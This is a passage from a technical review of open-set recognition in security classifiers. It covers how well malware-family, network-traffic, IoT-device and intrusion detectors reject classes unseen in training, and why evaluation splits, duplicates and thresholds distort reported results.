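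These scores favour CADE because they measure the same distance that its search minimises. He et al. added an independent check, a drift score based partly on the classifier's output. CADE's changes removed 97% of the distance to the reference file, but by the drift score the altered files were still more unusual than about 83% of the training files in the predicted family. A rival method removed only 36% of the distance but did slightly better on the drift score.

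An explanation also describes only how a file differs from one reference file. For Tinba, the features CADE selected included signs of the packer UPX. A repacked file from a known family might show the same signs, so the features can suggest where an analyst should look but can't establish that the family is new.

### Do unknown families land far from every centre?

CADE can detect an unknown family only if the encoder places its files away from the known clusters. There is some indirect theoretical support for expecting this. *Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm of Representation* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies how strongly a network's code responds to small changes in its input. It shows that pulling inputs of the same known class together weakens this response for known inputs, while pushing different classes apart strengthens it for unknown ones, so the two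 groups can become distinguishable even though training used only known classes. But CADE does not measure this sensitivity, and a file's code can be sensitive and still lie near the centre of a known cluster.

Networks can also place new and known inputs at the same point, which is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes how this happens when the part of the network that computes the codes is unconstrained. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that some new inputs are then exactly as far from the class centres as known inputs, so no distance threshold can separate them. Extra constraints on the space prevented the problem in that paper's example. CADE's reconstruction loss may help, since the decoder can't rebuild two different files from the same code. But training applies this loss only to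 known files, so the encoder can still discard whatever would identify a new family.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training normally causes this loss of information. A network learns small weights for features that don't help to separate known classes, even if those features would help to recognise an unknown one. In experiments with images, restoring some of the suppressed information improved the detection of unknown classes, which supports the idea.

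CADE's Android tests discard some information before training starts, because the feature list contains only permissions, web addresses and other items that occur in the training files. If a new family contacts 30 addresses that no known family uses, all 30 are missing from its description. CADE can detect that familiar features are absent or combined in a new way, but it can't detect the new features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) found that detectors limited to familiar features consistently missed anomalies made up of new ones.

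The experimental evidence is mixed. In the original test, the FakeDoc files lay 5.36 from the nearest centre on average, about half the margin of 10 that training tries to put between files of different families, but far enough for CADE to separate them from most known files. *FARM* (2026), a related system that trains on triplets, detected the Windows family Vobfus inconsistently because Vobfus behaves like the known families Fareit and Zbot. With the Windows family sfone withheld, the system built by Guldemir and colleagues had an F1 of 0.51, lower than the 0.74 it would have scored by flagging every file. Given the numbers of files in the test, it must have missed at least 40% of sfone.

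Other learned spaces give equally uneven results. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) converts files to images and reports an AUROC of 90.5% on 17 families absent from training. In *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD* (2026), a method tested on function-call graphs rejected only 4.48% of unknown files. Unknown families often land far from every centre, but they are not guaranteed to.

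### The limits of withholding one family at a time

Researchers who withhold a family from training know which files are new to the system and can compare the distances of those files with the distances of known files. Repeating the test with each family shows how much the result depends on the choice of family, which an average over one mixed set would hide.

The eight Android runs are not independent, though, because any two share six of their seven known families and all eight draw on the same collection. They also use families with at least 100 files each, and these may not represent the small families that analysts meet first. The network experiment has only three runs.

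The test also includes every file from each withheld family, even those as old as the training data. In practice, a new family arrives after training, perhaps with new programming tools and new versions of Android. These could make its files easier to notice, but they would change files from known families too. *LAMDA* (2025) followed ten common Android families from 2014 to 2024 and found that some kept much the same features from year to year while others, such as Umpay, changed sharply.

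The standard test counts all such changes in known families as false alarms, because its labels record only whether a family was present in training. Guldemir and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also note that several unknown families may arrive at once, which a test with one withheld family cannot reproduce. If two new families landed close together and far from every known centre, CADE would correctly flag both but put them in a single ranked list, and the analyst would still have to work out that there were two families.

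## Windows malware families withheld from training: the call-graph test of 2026

CADE's best published figures depend on a stopping point that an analyst could find only with the true labels. Junru Zhu and three co-authors avoided this problem in *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD* (September 2026) by setting the rejection threshold without any files from the withheld family. The system rejected 4.48% of that family's files, slightly below its rejection rate for known files.

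### Programs as graphs

In a function-call graph, each function in a program (a block of code that does one job) is a node, and an arrow runs from each function to the functions it calls. Malware authors can reorder instructions to change a file's bytes and evade signatures, but Hossain, Ziarek and colleagues explain in *Better Call Graphs* (2025) that such edits have little effect on the graph.

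Zhu and colleagues gave their classifier only the shape of the call graph, with no information about what each function does. Each function starts as five numbers: the logarithms of how many functions call it, how many it calls and the sum of the two, plus two flags for functions that nothing calls and functions that call nothing.

The classifier is a graph isomorphism network, or GIN. In each round, it adds a function's numbers to those of its neighbours and passes the sum through a small neural network. After three rounds, a function's numbers reflect its surroundings up to three calls away. The GIN then combines averages and maxima over all functions into 64 numbers that represent the whole program. It learns this through ordinary training on the known families.

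The researchers wanted to know whether communities, groups of functions that mostly call one another, help reveal new families. They described each program's communities with eight numbers, such as how many there are and how evenly sized they are. Large programs tend to have more communities, so these numbers partly measure size. They therefore fitted a linear model to predict the community numbers from eight general measurements, including the number of functions and calls, and kept only the part it could not predict. If the model predicts 40 communities for a program that has 55, the remainder reflects the extra 15.

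### The nearest-prototype score

The 64 numbers and the eight community remainders together form a list $\bar h(x)$ for each file $x$. The researchers rescaled the two parts so that the longer one would not dominate. Averaging the lists of a family's training files gives its prototype, $\mu_c$, and the rejection score is the distance to the nearest prototype:

$$s(x)=\min_c\lVert\bar h(x)-\mu_c\rVert_2.$$

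Unlike CADE's score, this one makes no adjustment for how spread out each family is.

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores of known validation files, which the GIN does not train on. With 2,700 such files, about 135 would score above it. The researchers compared this score with a version that uses the eight general measurements instead of the community remainders. They also tested maximum probability, entropy and energy, three of the confidence scores described earlier.

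### Duplicates, splits and seeds

The source dataset contains 46,714 graphs, many of them duplicates. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC SGG Dataset 2024*, another collection of call graphs, also contains identical graphs from different files. Its documentation suggests that malware authors may have altered the files to evade detection without changing their call graphs.

Duplicate files can make a classifier look much better than it is. Hossain and colleagues found that about 40% of one Android collection and 41% of another consisted of duplicates. When they removed the duplicates from the second, a GIN's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) fell from 92.5% to 77.3%. Duplicates can also inflate the results of a rejection test. A test file from a known family gets a low rejection score if it has a duplicate in the training data, which makes the unknown files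 easier to distinguish.

Zhu and colleagues removed duplicate graphs with a Weisfeiler–Lehman signature. This method labels every function, repeatedly updates each label using those of the function's neighbours, and summarises the result. Graphs with the same signature almost always have the same structure. They kept one graph per signature, or none if the signature appeared under two family names, which left 20,870 graphs.

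Removing the conflicting graphs made the test easier in one respect, because no score based on the graph alone can accept an old family's graph and reject an identical one from a new family. Real malware may well include such cases, but they can't explain the poor results here.

Before they saw any results, the researchers chose to withhold five of the 23 malware families with at least 100 graphs: BazaLoader (859 graphs), Zeus (1,045), Mirai (1,212), WannaCry (2,714) and winwebsec (2,996). They withheld one at a time and divided the other 22 families into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. For each withheld family, they trained three networks from different random seeds, for 15 runs in total. They did not use the withheld family for training, scaling, building prototypes or setting thresholds.

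### Ranking results

The table gives averages over the 15 runs. For OSCR, which also requires correct names for the known files, higher is better.

| Rejection score | AUROC | FPR at 95% unknown recall | Area under OSCR curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum probability | 0.601 | 0.715 | 0.284 |
| Entropy | 0.615 | 0.710 | 0.282 |
| Energy | 0.607 | 0.774 | 0.256 |
| Prototype with general measurements | 0.520 | 0.894 | 0.181 |
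| Prototype with community remainders | 0.532 | 0.916 | 0.173 |

Entropy had the highest AUROC, 0.61, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The community prototype scored 0.53, barely better than a random order. Its average precision across all levels of recall was 38%. A random order would have scored about 37%, the share of unknown files in the average test set implied by the file counts.

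In the earlier stream of 10,000 files, 200 of them unknown, catching 190 of the unknown files with the community prototype would also mean rejecting about 8,980 of the 9,800 known files. With entropy, it would mean rejecting about 6,960 of them.

### A threshold that meets its target and still fails

The threshold for the community prototype was meant to accept 95% of known files. In the test sets, it accepted 94.93% of known files and 95.52% of unknown ones. The version with general measurements did slightly worse, accepting 96.08% of unknown files.

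At these rates, the system would reject about 9 of the 200 files from the new family and 497 files from known families, giving analysts a queue of 506. A random selection of 506 files from the stream would contain, on average, 10 from the new family.

A threshold set this way controls only how many known files the system accepts. Let $F_{\text{known}}$ and $F_{\text{unknown}}$ give the share of each group that scores at or below a given value. The threshold $t$ and the resulting unknown recall are

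$$F_{\text{known}}(t)=0.95,\qquad \text{unknown recall}=1-F_{\text{unknown}}(t).$$

The first equation does not determine what share of unknown files the threshold rejects. That share is 5% if unknown files score exactly like known ones, and 100% if they all score higher than every known file. The operator would see the same 95% acceptance on validation data in both cases. More validation files would make that 95% more precise but would not improve recall.

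A small adjustment to the threshold would not have helped much either, because most of the unknown files that the system accepted were well below it. They were 1.09 units below on average, while the most familiar-looking unknown file in a typical run was only 1.61 units below.

The community features did improve the naming of accepted known files. Macro F1 on those files was 0.014 higher on average than with the general measurements, and it rose whichever of the five families was withheld. Zhu and colleagues explain that naming and rejection use different parts of the same measurement. Suppose a file lies 2.0 units from the right prototype and 2.1 from the wrong one, and new features change these distances to 1.8 and 2.4. The gap between the distances grows, so the correct name is easier to choose. But the same change in a file from a new family would move it closer to a known family and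 make it harder to reject.

### Opposite effects in two families

Compared with the general measurements, the community features raised AUROC by 0.113 when winwebsec was withheld from training and lowered it by 0.077 when WannaCry was withheld. The average change over all five families was an increase of 0.012, which is not representative of either family. The community version made 613 rejections of unknown files that the general version did not make, and 290 of these were of winwebsec files.

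Program size may partly explain the reversal. The community prototype's score correlated at about −0.4 with the number of functions, so larger programs tended to look more familiar, and a new family of large programs may be harder to detect. The linear model was supposed to prevent this, but it could remove only straight-line relationships found in the known families. The community features lowered the FPR at 95% unknown recall by 4 percentage points among the smallest quarter of programs and raised it by 2 to 6 points in the other three quarters. Zhu and colleagues do not treat these correlations as proof that size caused the reversal.

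A security team can't choose which malware family it will face next, so an improvement that appears with winwebsec but not with WannaCry is of little use, even if the average improvement is positive.

### Five families are five observations

The test provides five observations of how the method handles a new family, one for each withheld family. The 15 runs produced 26,478 decisions on unknown files, but these decisions are not independent, because three networks judged each file and files from the same family resemble each other.

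Zhu and colleagues therefore averaged the three seeds for each family and applied a sign-flip test to the five results. If two methods are equally good, each family's difference is as likely to favour one as the other. Five families allow $2^5=32$ patterns of signs, and the most extreme are the two in which every family favours the same method. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

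$$\frac{2}{32}=0.0625.$$

The community features gave a worse FPR at 95% unknown recall for all five families, but this result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. With a sixth family showing the same result, the p-value would have been 0.031. Treating all 15 runs as independent would give a badly misleading p-value of 0.00006.

This limit applies to comparisons between methods. It casts little doubt on the low rejection rate in these five families, though the rate could differ in other families.

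Testing only a few families would limit the conclusions from a success just as much. If a system had caught all five families, and they were a random sample of new families, one could be 95% confident only that it would catch at least 55% of such families, because $0.55^5\approx0.05$. With 75 families and no failures, the figure would be 96%. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that makes a test of that size possible. The dataset's test period contains 2,709 files from 75 families that are absent from the training period and have at least ten files each.

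### A classifier that barely knew its own families

The main objection to the call-graph test is that its classifier was poor. Its macro F1 on known families was 0.25 when it chose the most probable family and 0.21 when it chose the nearest community prototype. In the pooled results, the prototype system accepted and correctly named only 28% of known files. Since it accepted about 95% of them, roughly 70% of its accepted answers on known files were wrong. A network that can't tell Zeus from the other known families has probably learned little that would distinguish a new family.

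Zhu and colleagues reply that every score used the same network, and entropy still beat the prototypes. This is a good defence of their comparison between scores, but it doesn't show that call graphs are unsuitable for finding new families or that a stronger classifier would fail in the same way.

Earlier results on the same source dataset are much higher. *FCG-MFD*, the 2025 paper in which Hadi, Cao and colleagues introduced the dataset, reports F1 scores above 99%. Duplicates may explain part of the gap, but the features also differ, because *FCG-MFD* used the content of the functions as well as the shape of the graph.

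Other studies also suggest that a call graph's shape alone is weak evidence of a program's malware family. Hossain and colleagues trained a GIN on simple counts of calls in 10,057 Android apps with no duplicate graphs, and it reached a macro F1 of 3.5% for families. A random forest that also used information such as permissions and file size reached 21.5%. Both scores are low partly because the collection has 126 family labels, many with few examples.

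Jia and Chan (2022) kept more of the program's content in *Representation Learning with Function Call Graph Transformations for Malware Open Set Recognition*. Each node in their graphs represented a group of functions with similar instructions. On nine families from the Microsoft contest, six known and three unknown, their best method had an AUROC of 0.947. Across thresholds that rejected at most 10% of known files, its recall averaged about 63%. On a small Android collection, their best AUROC was 0.883, but recall over the same range averaged only about 27%.

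These results make it likely that Zhu and colleagues lost useful information when they reduced functions to counts. They don't prove it, because Jia and Chan worked with fewer families and don't mention removing duplicate graphs. Jia and Chan also ran significance tests on 30 runs that came from only three choices of unknown families, each repeated ten times, which overstates the evidence.

### New families in BODMAS

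*BODMAS* (Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, 2021), an older Windows dataset, shows how new families affect classifiers that use features other than call graphs. It contains 57,293 malicious files from 581 families, dating from August 2019 to September 2020, and 77,142 benign files. The features are 2,381 numbers drawn from each file's headers, imported functions, bytes and text strings.

They first trained a malware detector on roughly one month of data and tested it on each of the next 12 months. The table gives the share of malware it labelled benign in five of those months. The last column is an estimate, calculated from the published miss rates, of how much of the malware came from families absent from training.

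| Month | Missed, known families | Missed, new families | New families' share of malware |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2019 | 3.39% | 43.04% | 3.5% |
| January 2020 | 2.16% | 26.97% | 3.3% |
| April 2020 | 2.45% | 8.05% | 5.2% |
| July 2020 | 5.16% | 6.80% | 20% |
| September 2020 | 5.78% | 16.35% | 14% |

In October, new families made up 3.5% of the malware but about 31% of the malware the detector missed. By July they were almost no harder to detect than known families, so being new to the detector does not by itself make a family hard to detect. As in Transcendent's Android test, these figures measure missed malware, not failures to recognise a family as new.

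The last column also shows roughly how common unknown families are. Their share tended to grow as the training data aged. In *EMBER2024*, where training covers a full year, the 75 new families account for only about 0.9% of the malicious test files, though that count excludes new families with fewer than ten files. Both figures are far below the 37% in the average call-graph test.

In a second experiment in *BODMAS*, Yang and colleagues trained a family classifier with no reject option on ten families. Its top two guesses included the correct family for more than 98% of later files from those families, but for about 20% to 60% of all later malware, depending on the month. The lower range was close to the best possible result because many of the later files belonged to none of the ten families.

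Training on more families left fewer files without a correct label but made the known families harder to tell apart. With 40 families, top-two accuracy on known families dropped to 70% or lower in some months. One known family, sfone, caused much of this drop. It had 52 training files, and 2,491 more arrived in May and June 2020, possibly including new variants. A reject option might have caught many of them, but it would have been detecting drift in a known family rather than an unknown family.

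### Why a known-only threshold worked better on BODMAS

The *BODMAS* paper contains no test of rejection, but Guldemir and colleagues later ran one on seven of its families. For each of a family's clusters, their triplet autoencoder sets the threshold at the distance from the cluster's centre to its furthest training file, excluding outliers. Like the call-graph threshold, it is set without using unknown files. The last column below is calculated from the number of files in each test.

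| Withheld family | F1 | F1 if every file is flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| berbew | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| ganelp | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| dinwod | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| small | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| sillyp2p | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| mira | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| sfone | 0.51 | 0.74 |

To score 0.99 on berbew, the system must have caught at least 97% of berbew files while flagging no more than about 2% of known files. A threshold set only on known files can therefore work very well if the new family lies beyond the known families in the learned space. The same procedure was nearly useless for mira and worse than flagging everything for sfone, and the operator could not have foreseen either failure from the known data.

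Features are one likely reason for the better results, because a file's headers, imports and strings contain clues that a bare call graph leaves out. The training also differed. Training on triplets pulls files from the same family together and pushes other families away, while Zhu and colleagues trained their network only to classify files by family.

The selection of families probably helped too. Guldemir and colleagues used six known families in each run, compared with 22 in the call-graph test, so a file from an unknown family could be mistaken for fewer known ones. This is consistent with CADE's recall, which fell as its number of known families grew. Guldemir and colleagues also excluded packed files, since packing can hide a family's usual features.

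The family labels in BODMAS and FCG-MFD differ less in quality than they might seem to. Scripts similar to AVClass derived most of the BODMAS labels from antivirus results, and analysts labelled only about 1% of the malware by hand, though Yang and colleagues call the labels well curated. FCG-MFD draws on six public malware collections, and Zhu and colleagues had to discard graphs that appeared under more than one family name. In either test, naming errors could have caused samples from known families to be counted as unknown, or the reverse.

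A direct comparison would use the same files, families and labels with both kinds of features. This could be done with BODMAS, because the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity has generated call graphs for its files.

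## Network traffic: applications, devices and attacks never seen in training

Encryption hides the contents of a network connection, so a traffic classifier must rely on features such as the size, direction and timing of packets. The call-graph classifier was similarly limited, because its input showed how a program's functions were connected but not what they did. Rejecting unknown classes has worked better with traffic than with call graphs, though results vary widely from one unknown class to the next.

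### Three applications left out of training

Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, used 5G Traffic, a public collection of 75 recordings from a commercial 5G network. Each recording captures one of 15 applications. They cut the recordings into 164,348 flows and trained a neural network to turn each flow into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers. Part of the training pulled embeddings of the same class together and pushed those of different classes apart, much as CADE's contrastive loss does.

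The training data excluded three applications: Microsoft Teams, the game Teamfight Tactics and the game-streaming service GeForce Now. The test compared 7,509 flows from these three with 25,350 flows from known applications. All four rejection rules used the same embeddings, so any difference in their results comes from the rules and not from the neural network.

Two of the rules were maximum softmax probability and energy. The other two start from a prototype, the average embedding of each known class. The cosine rule uses the angle between a flow's embedding and the nearest prototype. Mahalanobis distance takes into account how known flows vary:

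$$D_c(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)},$$

where $z$ is the flow's embedding, $\mu_c$ is the prototype of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the training flows around their prototypes. A gap of 2 counts for little in a direction where known flows often differ by that much, and for a lot in a direction where they rarely differ by 0.1.

The table gives averages over 15 runs. The last two columns use a threshold that accepts 95% of known flows.

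| Rejection rule | AUROC | Unknown flows accepted | Unknown recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.935 | 32.8% | 67.2% |
| Cosine to nearest prototype | 0.929 | 35.9% | 64.1% |
| Energy | 0.896 | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.855 | 55.9% | 44.1% |

Sharma and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of unknown flows accepted. In the earlier stream of 10,000 samples, 200 of them unknown, every rule would reject 490 known samples at this threshold. Mahalanobis distance would also reject about 134 unknown samples and softmax about 88, so unknown samples would make up 21% of all rejections with Mahalanobis distance and 15% with softmax.

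Sharma and colleagues conclude that distance-based rejection beats softmax thresholding, but energy, which is not a distance, did as well as the cosine rule at this threshold. The results fit about equally well with a simpler explanation, that softmax does badly because it discards the overall level of the raw scores.

The share of unknown flows accepted also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points for each rule. (Elsewhere the paper gives 34% for the cosine rule and 61% for softmax, apparently from a different set of runs.) All 15 runs used the same three unknown applications, so the extra runs provide little evidence of how often the rules would accept flows from a fourth.

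Sharma and colleagues found that the cosine rule rejected unknown flows better without the training objectives they had added to pull classes together or push them apart. Removing all of these objectives raised the rule's AUROC from 0.919 to 0.949 and cut the share of unknown flows it accepted from 34.1% to 25.2%. They had expected their training method to explain the rule's success.

### How the split changes the result

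The main finding of the same work is that scores depend heavily on how flows are divided into training and test sets. Researchers usually assign flows at random, which puts flows from every recording in both sets. The network's macro F1 on 5G Traffic was 0.992 with a random split, but 0.567 when Sharma and colleagues kept each recording entirely in one set. AppScanner, a much simpler method from 2016, fell from 0.996 to 0.640.

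Each recording contains only one application, so a classifier can identify the application by recognising the recording. A decision tree given only the recording's identifier scored 0.983 with the random split and exactly zero with the stricter one.

The right precaution depends on how the data was produced. CESNET-QUIC22 holds a month of traffic from many users and servers on a national research network. Keeping each day's flows on one side of the train-test split made almost no difference to the score (0.780 against 0.781). Keeping each server's flows on one side lowered it to 0.588, because the server largely determines the label. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing each identifier alone before training anything, then choosing the split that makes all of them useless for predicting the label.

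These scores measure how well the network identifies known classes, and Sharma and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for rejection. A random split would probably make rejection look better than it is too, because the known test flows would come from recordings that the network had trained on, while every flow from an unknown application would come from a new recording. A rejection score could then separate the two groups by how familiar the recording looks. Duplicate call graphs cause a similar problem, and the timestamps in CADE's intrusion experiment may too.

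The stricter split can leave an application out of training entirely, because some applications have only one or two recordings. In one split, all the Roblox flows went into the test set, and the only training examples of its service category, "metaverse", came from another app, Zepeto. Roblox was then an unknown application in a known category. Whether the system should have rejected its flows depends on whether the operator wants to recognise applications or categories.

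### Household devices

A network operator can watch a device for days before deciding what kind it is. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Functions*, identify devices from the network services they use, where a service is a protocol and port number such as TCP/443, the usual one for encrypted web pages. Their data came from an internet provider's test lab and covered 18 months. They treated 13 device types as known and 22 others, which joined the lab in 2020, as unknown.

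In the best-performing version, they divide eight days of traffic into 2,048 slices of about 5.6 minutes and count the slices in which each service appears. An Amazon Echo uses only four services. One camera in the lab contacted a long and changing list of ports, but most of them so rarely that they barely affect the counts. The system compares a device's counts $a$ with the stored counts $b$ of each known type, using cosine similarity:

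$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The similarity is 1 when two devices use the same services in the same proportions, however much traffic they produce. Two of the known devices, Nature Remo and Qrio Hub, use only TCP/443, so their similarity is 1 and the system can tell them apart only by traffic volume. An unseen device that used only TCP/443 would also score 1 against them, so no similarity threshold could reject it.

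Azizi and colleagues built the fingerprints from 2019 traffic and added a new one whenever a device settled into a different pattern. They set the rejection threshold three standard deviations below the average similarity between a device and its own fingerprints. The unseen types then fell into three groups:

| Unseen device types | Share of the time rejected |
|---:|---|
| 10 | Over 99% |
| 3 | Over 50% |
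| 9 | Not reliably rejected |

The system rejected unseen devices 63% of the time overall, but few of the 22 types had a rate close to that. About 80% of the wrongly accepted traffic was labeled as one of two known types, 49% as a JVCKENWOOD camera and 31% as the Line Clova Wave, a voice assistant. The camera's precision fell by as much as 0.90, so in the worst case at least nine in ten samples labeled as the camera came from other devices.

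The rate at which known devices were wrongly rejected was just as uneven. If similarities followed a bell curve, a threshold three standard deviations below the mean would reject about 0.1% of known samples. In the 2020 test it rejected 47% of samples from a Sony Bravia television, 34% from a Philips Hue Bridge and 16% from a Panasonic doorphone. One likely reason is that the devices had changed since 2019. Another is that Azizi and colleagues measured typical similarities on data from the same months they used to build the fingerprints, which makes known devices look more consistent than they are.

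The test has many samples but few independent ones. Each eight-day sample starts one day after the previous one and shares seven days with it, so the 359 samples per known device cover only about 45 non-overlapping periods. For unseen devices, the most important sample size is the number of device types, which is 22.

### Unknown services with familiar behaviour

Saleem, Islam and Islam (2026), in *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation*, found even stronger absorption. They studied four anonymity networks, which hide who is communicating with whom, and withheld one service at a time, such as video or email, from training. They used two standard decision-tree methods, a random forest and XGBoost, and labeled a flow unknown if its highest class probability fell below a threshold.

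When they withheld video on FreeNet, 88% of its flows received the label "browsing". On I2P, 83% of peer-to-peer flows received the label of the file-transfer service FTP, a natural confusion because both services move files. The classifiers were no less confident about these flows than about known ones:

| Network | XGBoost macro F1, all services known | Average confidence, known | Average confidence, unknown | Gain in F1 from rejection |
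|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tor | 78.5% | 81.2% | 67.7% | 8.5 points |
| I2P | 88.8% | 92.3% | 92.9% | 0.0 points |
| ZeroNet | 89.8% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 3.2 points |
| FreeNet | 95.9% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 2.7 points |

The last column compares XGBoost with and without rejection on a mix of known and unknown services. Only Tor had a clear gap in confidence, and it also gained the most from rejection.

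*Known Meets Unknown* (2025), a paper on images, attributes this kind of failure to the classes themselves. It measures uncertainty by making small changes to a network's parameters, and finds that this method works less well when an unknown class overlaps a known one. If peer-to-peer and FTP flows look the same in the chosen features, a better estimate of uncertainty cannot separate them. Different features might, because the services may still differ in ways the chosen features don't capture.

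### Reciprocal points

Attack recognition raises the same problem with higher stakes. In *RPM-Net* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues reverse the usual role of a class centre. Instead of a prototype that members of a class should lie near, each known class $k$ gets a reciprocal point $P^k$, which represents what the class is not. Training moves members of the class away from it. The distance between a flow's embedding $z$, a list of $m$ numbers, and the point is

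$$d(z,P^k)=\frac{\lVert z-P^k\rVert^2}{m}-\frac{z\cdot P^k}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert P^k\rVert}.$$

The system assigns each flow to the class whose reciprocal point is farthest from it. If that distance is below a threshold, it rejects the flow as unknown. Training adds a further penalty when a flow lies more than a learned distance from its own class's point, which stops the known classes from spreading outwards without limit. The design is meant to arrange known attacks in a ring around an empty middle, where unknown attacks should land.

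Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the reciprocal points for classes A and B are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A flow at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 16 from A's point and 4 from B's, so the system assigns it to A, the class whose point is farther away. A flow at (0, 1) has a squared distance of 2 from both points. If the threshold is 5, the system rejects this flow because it is too close to both.

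A flow at (1, 10), however, has a distance of about 52 from A's point. The system would call it A with high confidence, although it lies far from every known flow. This is open-space risk again, this time in the outer region. The penalty on large distances applies only to known flows during training, so it does not guarantee that a new attack will stay near the middle.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two public attack-traffic datasets. In CICIDS2017, the five known classes were benign traffic, two denial-of-service attacks, port scanning and FTP password guessing, and four other attacks were the unknown classes. UNSW-NB15 had six known and three unknown classes. The table includes a plain softmax score and the extreme value machine, which models how far each class's label should extend. Average precision treats unknown attacks as the positive class.

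| Method | Known-class F1 | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **CICIDS2017** | | | |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.9996 | 0.707 | 0.105 |
| Extreme value machine | 0.608 | 0.960 | 0.297 |
| RPM-Net | 0.9987 | 0.960 | 0.652 |
| **UNSW-NB15** | | | |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.547 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Extreme value machine | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.832 |
| RPM-Net | 0.795 | 0.868 | 0.856 |

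On CICIDS2017, RPM-Net and the extreme value machine have the same AUROC, but RPM-Net's average precision is more than twice as high. RPM-Net must therefore have ranked more unknown attacks at the very top, where an analyst would look first. Average precision is not comparable between the two collections because it depends on how common unknown attacks are in the test. That probably explains why softmax has an average precision of 0.105 on one and 0.787 on the other, with fairly similar AUROCs.

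### A loss built around benign traffic

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, object that ordinary contrastive training gives every known attack a cluster, as in CADE, but does not control where a new attack lands. Their method, CLAD, clusters only benign traffic and simply requires attacks to be far from it.

Every embedding has length 1, and $d$ is a rescaled cosine distance that runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for the opposite one. For each benign flow $i$ in a training batch, the loss is

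$$\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}d_{ip}^2+\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{n\in N_i}(1-d_{in})^2,$$

where $P_i$ contains the other benign flows and $N_i$ the attacks. Two benign flows 60 degrees apart have a distance of 0.25, which contributes 0.06. An attack at a right angle to a benign flow contributes 0.25, and one in the opposite direction contributes nothing. At test time, CLAD flags flows that point away from the centre of benign traffic.

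The tests used Lycos2017, a corrected version of CICIDS2017 with about 1.8 million flows in 14 classes. Wilkie and colleagues withheld two attacks from training. Heartbleed steals data from a server's memory through a flaw in encryption software, and SQL injection inserts database commands into a web form. The last two columns give the share of benign flows that each method flags when it detects 95% of the attack's flows.

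| Method | AUROC, Heartbleed | AUROC, SQL injection | Benign flagged, Heartbleed | Benign flagged, SQL injection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLAD | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.072 | 0.996 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Autoencoder trained on benign traffic | 0.9998 | 0.778 | 0.1% | 34.4% |

The ordinary network ranked Heartbleed as safer than almost all benign traffic but detected SQL injection easily, probably because its training data included two other web attacks but nothing closely related to Heartbleed. The autoencoder, which was trained without any attacks, did well on Heartbleed and poorly on SQL injection, and only CLAD did well on both.

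Even 0.7% of the benign traffic is more than 3,600 flows, since the test set has over 500,000 benign ones. The recall estimates for the two withheld attacks may also be rough. The smallest class in the collection has 11 flows and is probably one of the two, since a class that small is hard to split between training and testing. If so, a single flow changes its recall by nine percentage points.

CLAD only detects whether a flow looks malicious. Its extension, CLOSR, also identifies known classes and rejects unknown ones, by giving each class a separate space with its own centre. Wilkie and colleagues reason that a new attack should be roughly perpendicular to every centre, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In 100 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of 0.1.

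The measurements in CLAD's space do not fit this picture well. In a further experiment, two withheld attacks had an average cosine distance of 0.043 from the benign centre, which corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees (a distance of 1 is perpendicular). Known attacks averaged 1.92, so the new attacks lay far closer to benign traffic than to known attacks. CLAD could still detect them because benign flows were even closer to the centre, at 0.004. With an ordinary contrastive loss, the new attacks were on average nearer to the benign centre than benign flows were.

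CLOSR nevertheless separated unknown attacks from known classes much better than the other methods did, with an AUROC of 0.974 against 0.720 for OpenMax and 0.721 for a Siamese network, which learns from pairs of flows. The Siamese network had the highest accuracy on known classes, 99.77%, compared with 99.53% for CLOSR. Wilkie and colleagues did not set a rejection threshold, so the AUROCs measure only how well each method ranks flows.

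### Does accuracy on known classes help?

On CICIDS2017 and Lycos2017, the method that was best at naming known classes was poor at recognising new ones, but RPM-Net was best at both on UNSW-NB15. Image research had suggested that the two abilities usually go together. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for recognising new ones, across several standard benchmarks and three training methods.

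That figure alone is weak evidence because some benchmarks are easier than others. Handwritten digits, for example, are easy to name and to tell from other digits, whatever the method. But the relationship also held within a single dataset. Among networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to known ones and 0.63 when they were not. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

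Vaze and colleagues then improved a plain softmax classifier with standard techniques, including longer training and more varied images. Its AUROC on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, rose from 57.7% to 82.7%. This is the most persuasive part of the work because they changed the classifier but not the test.

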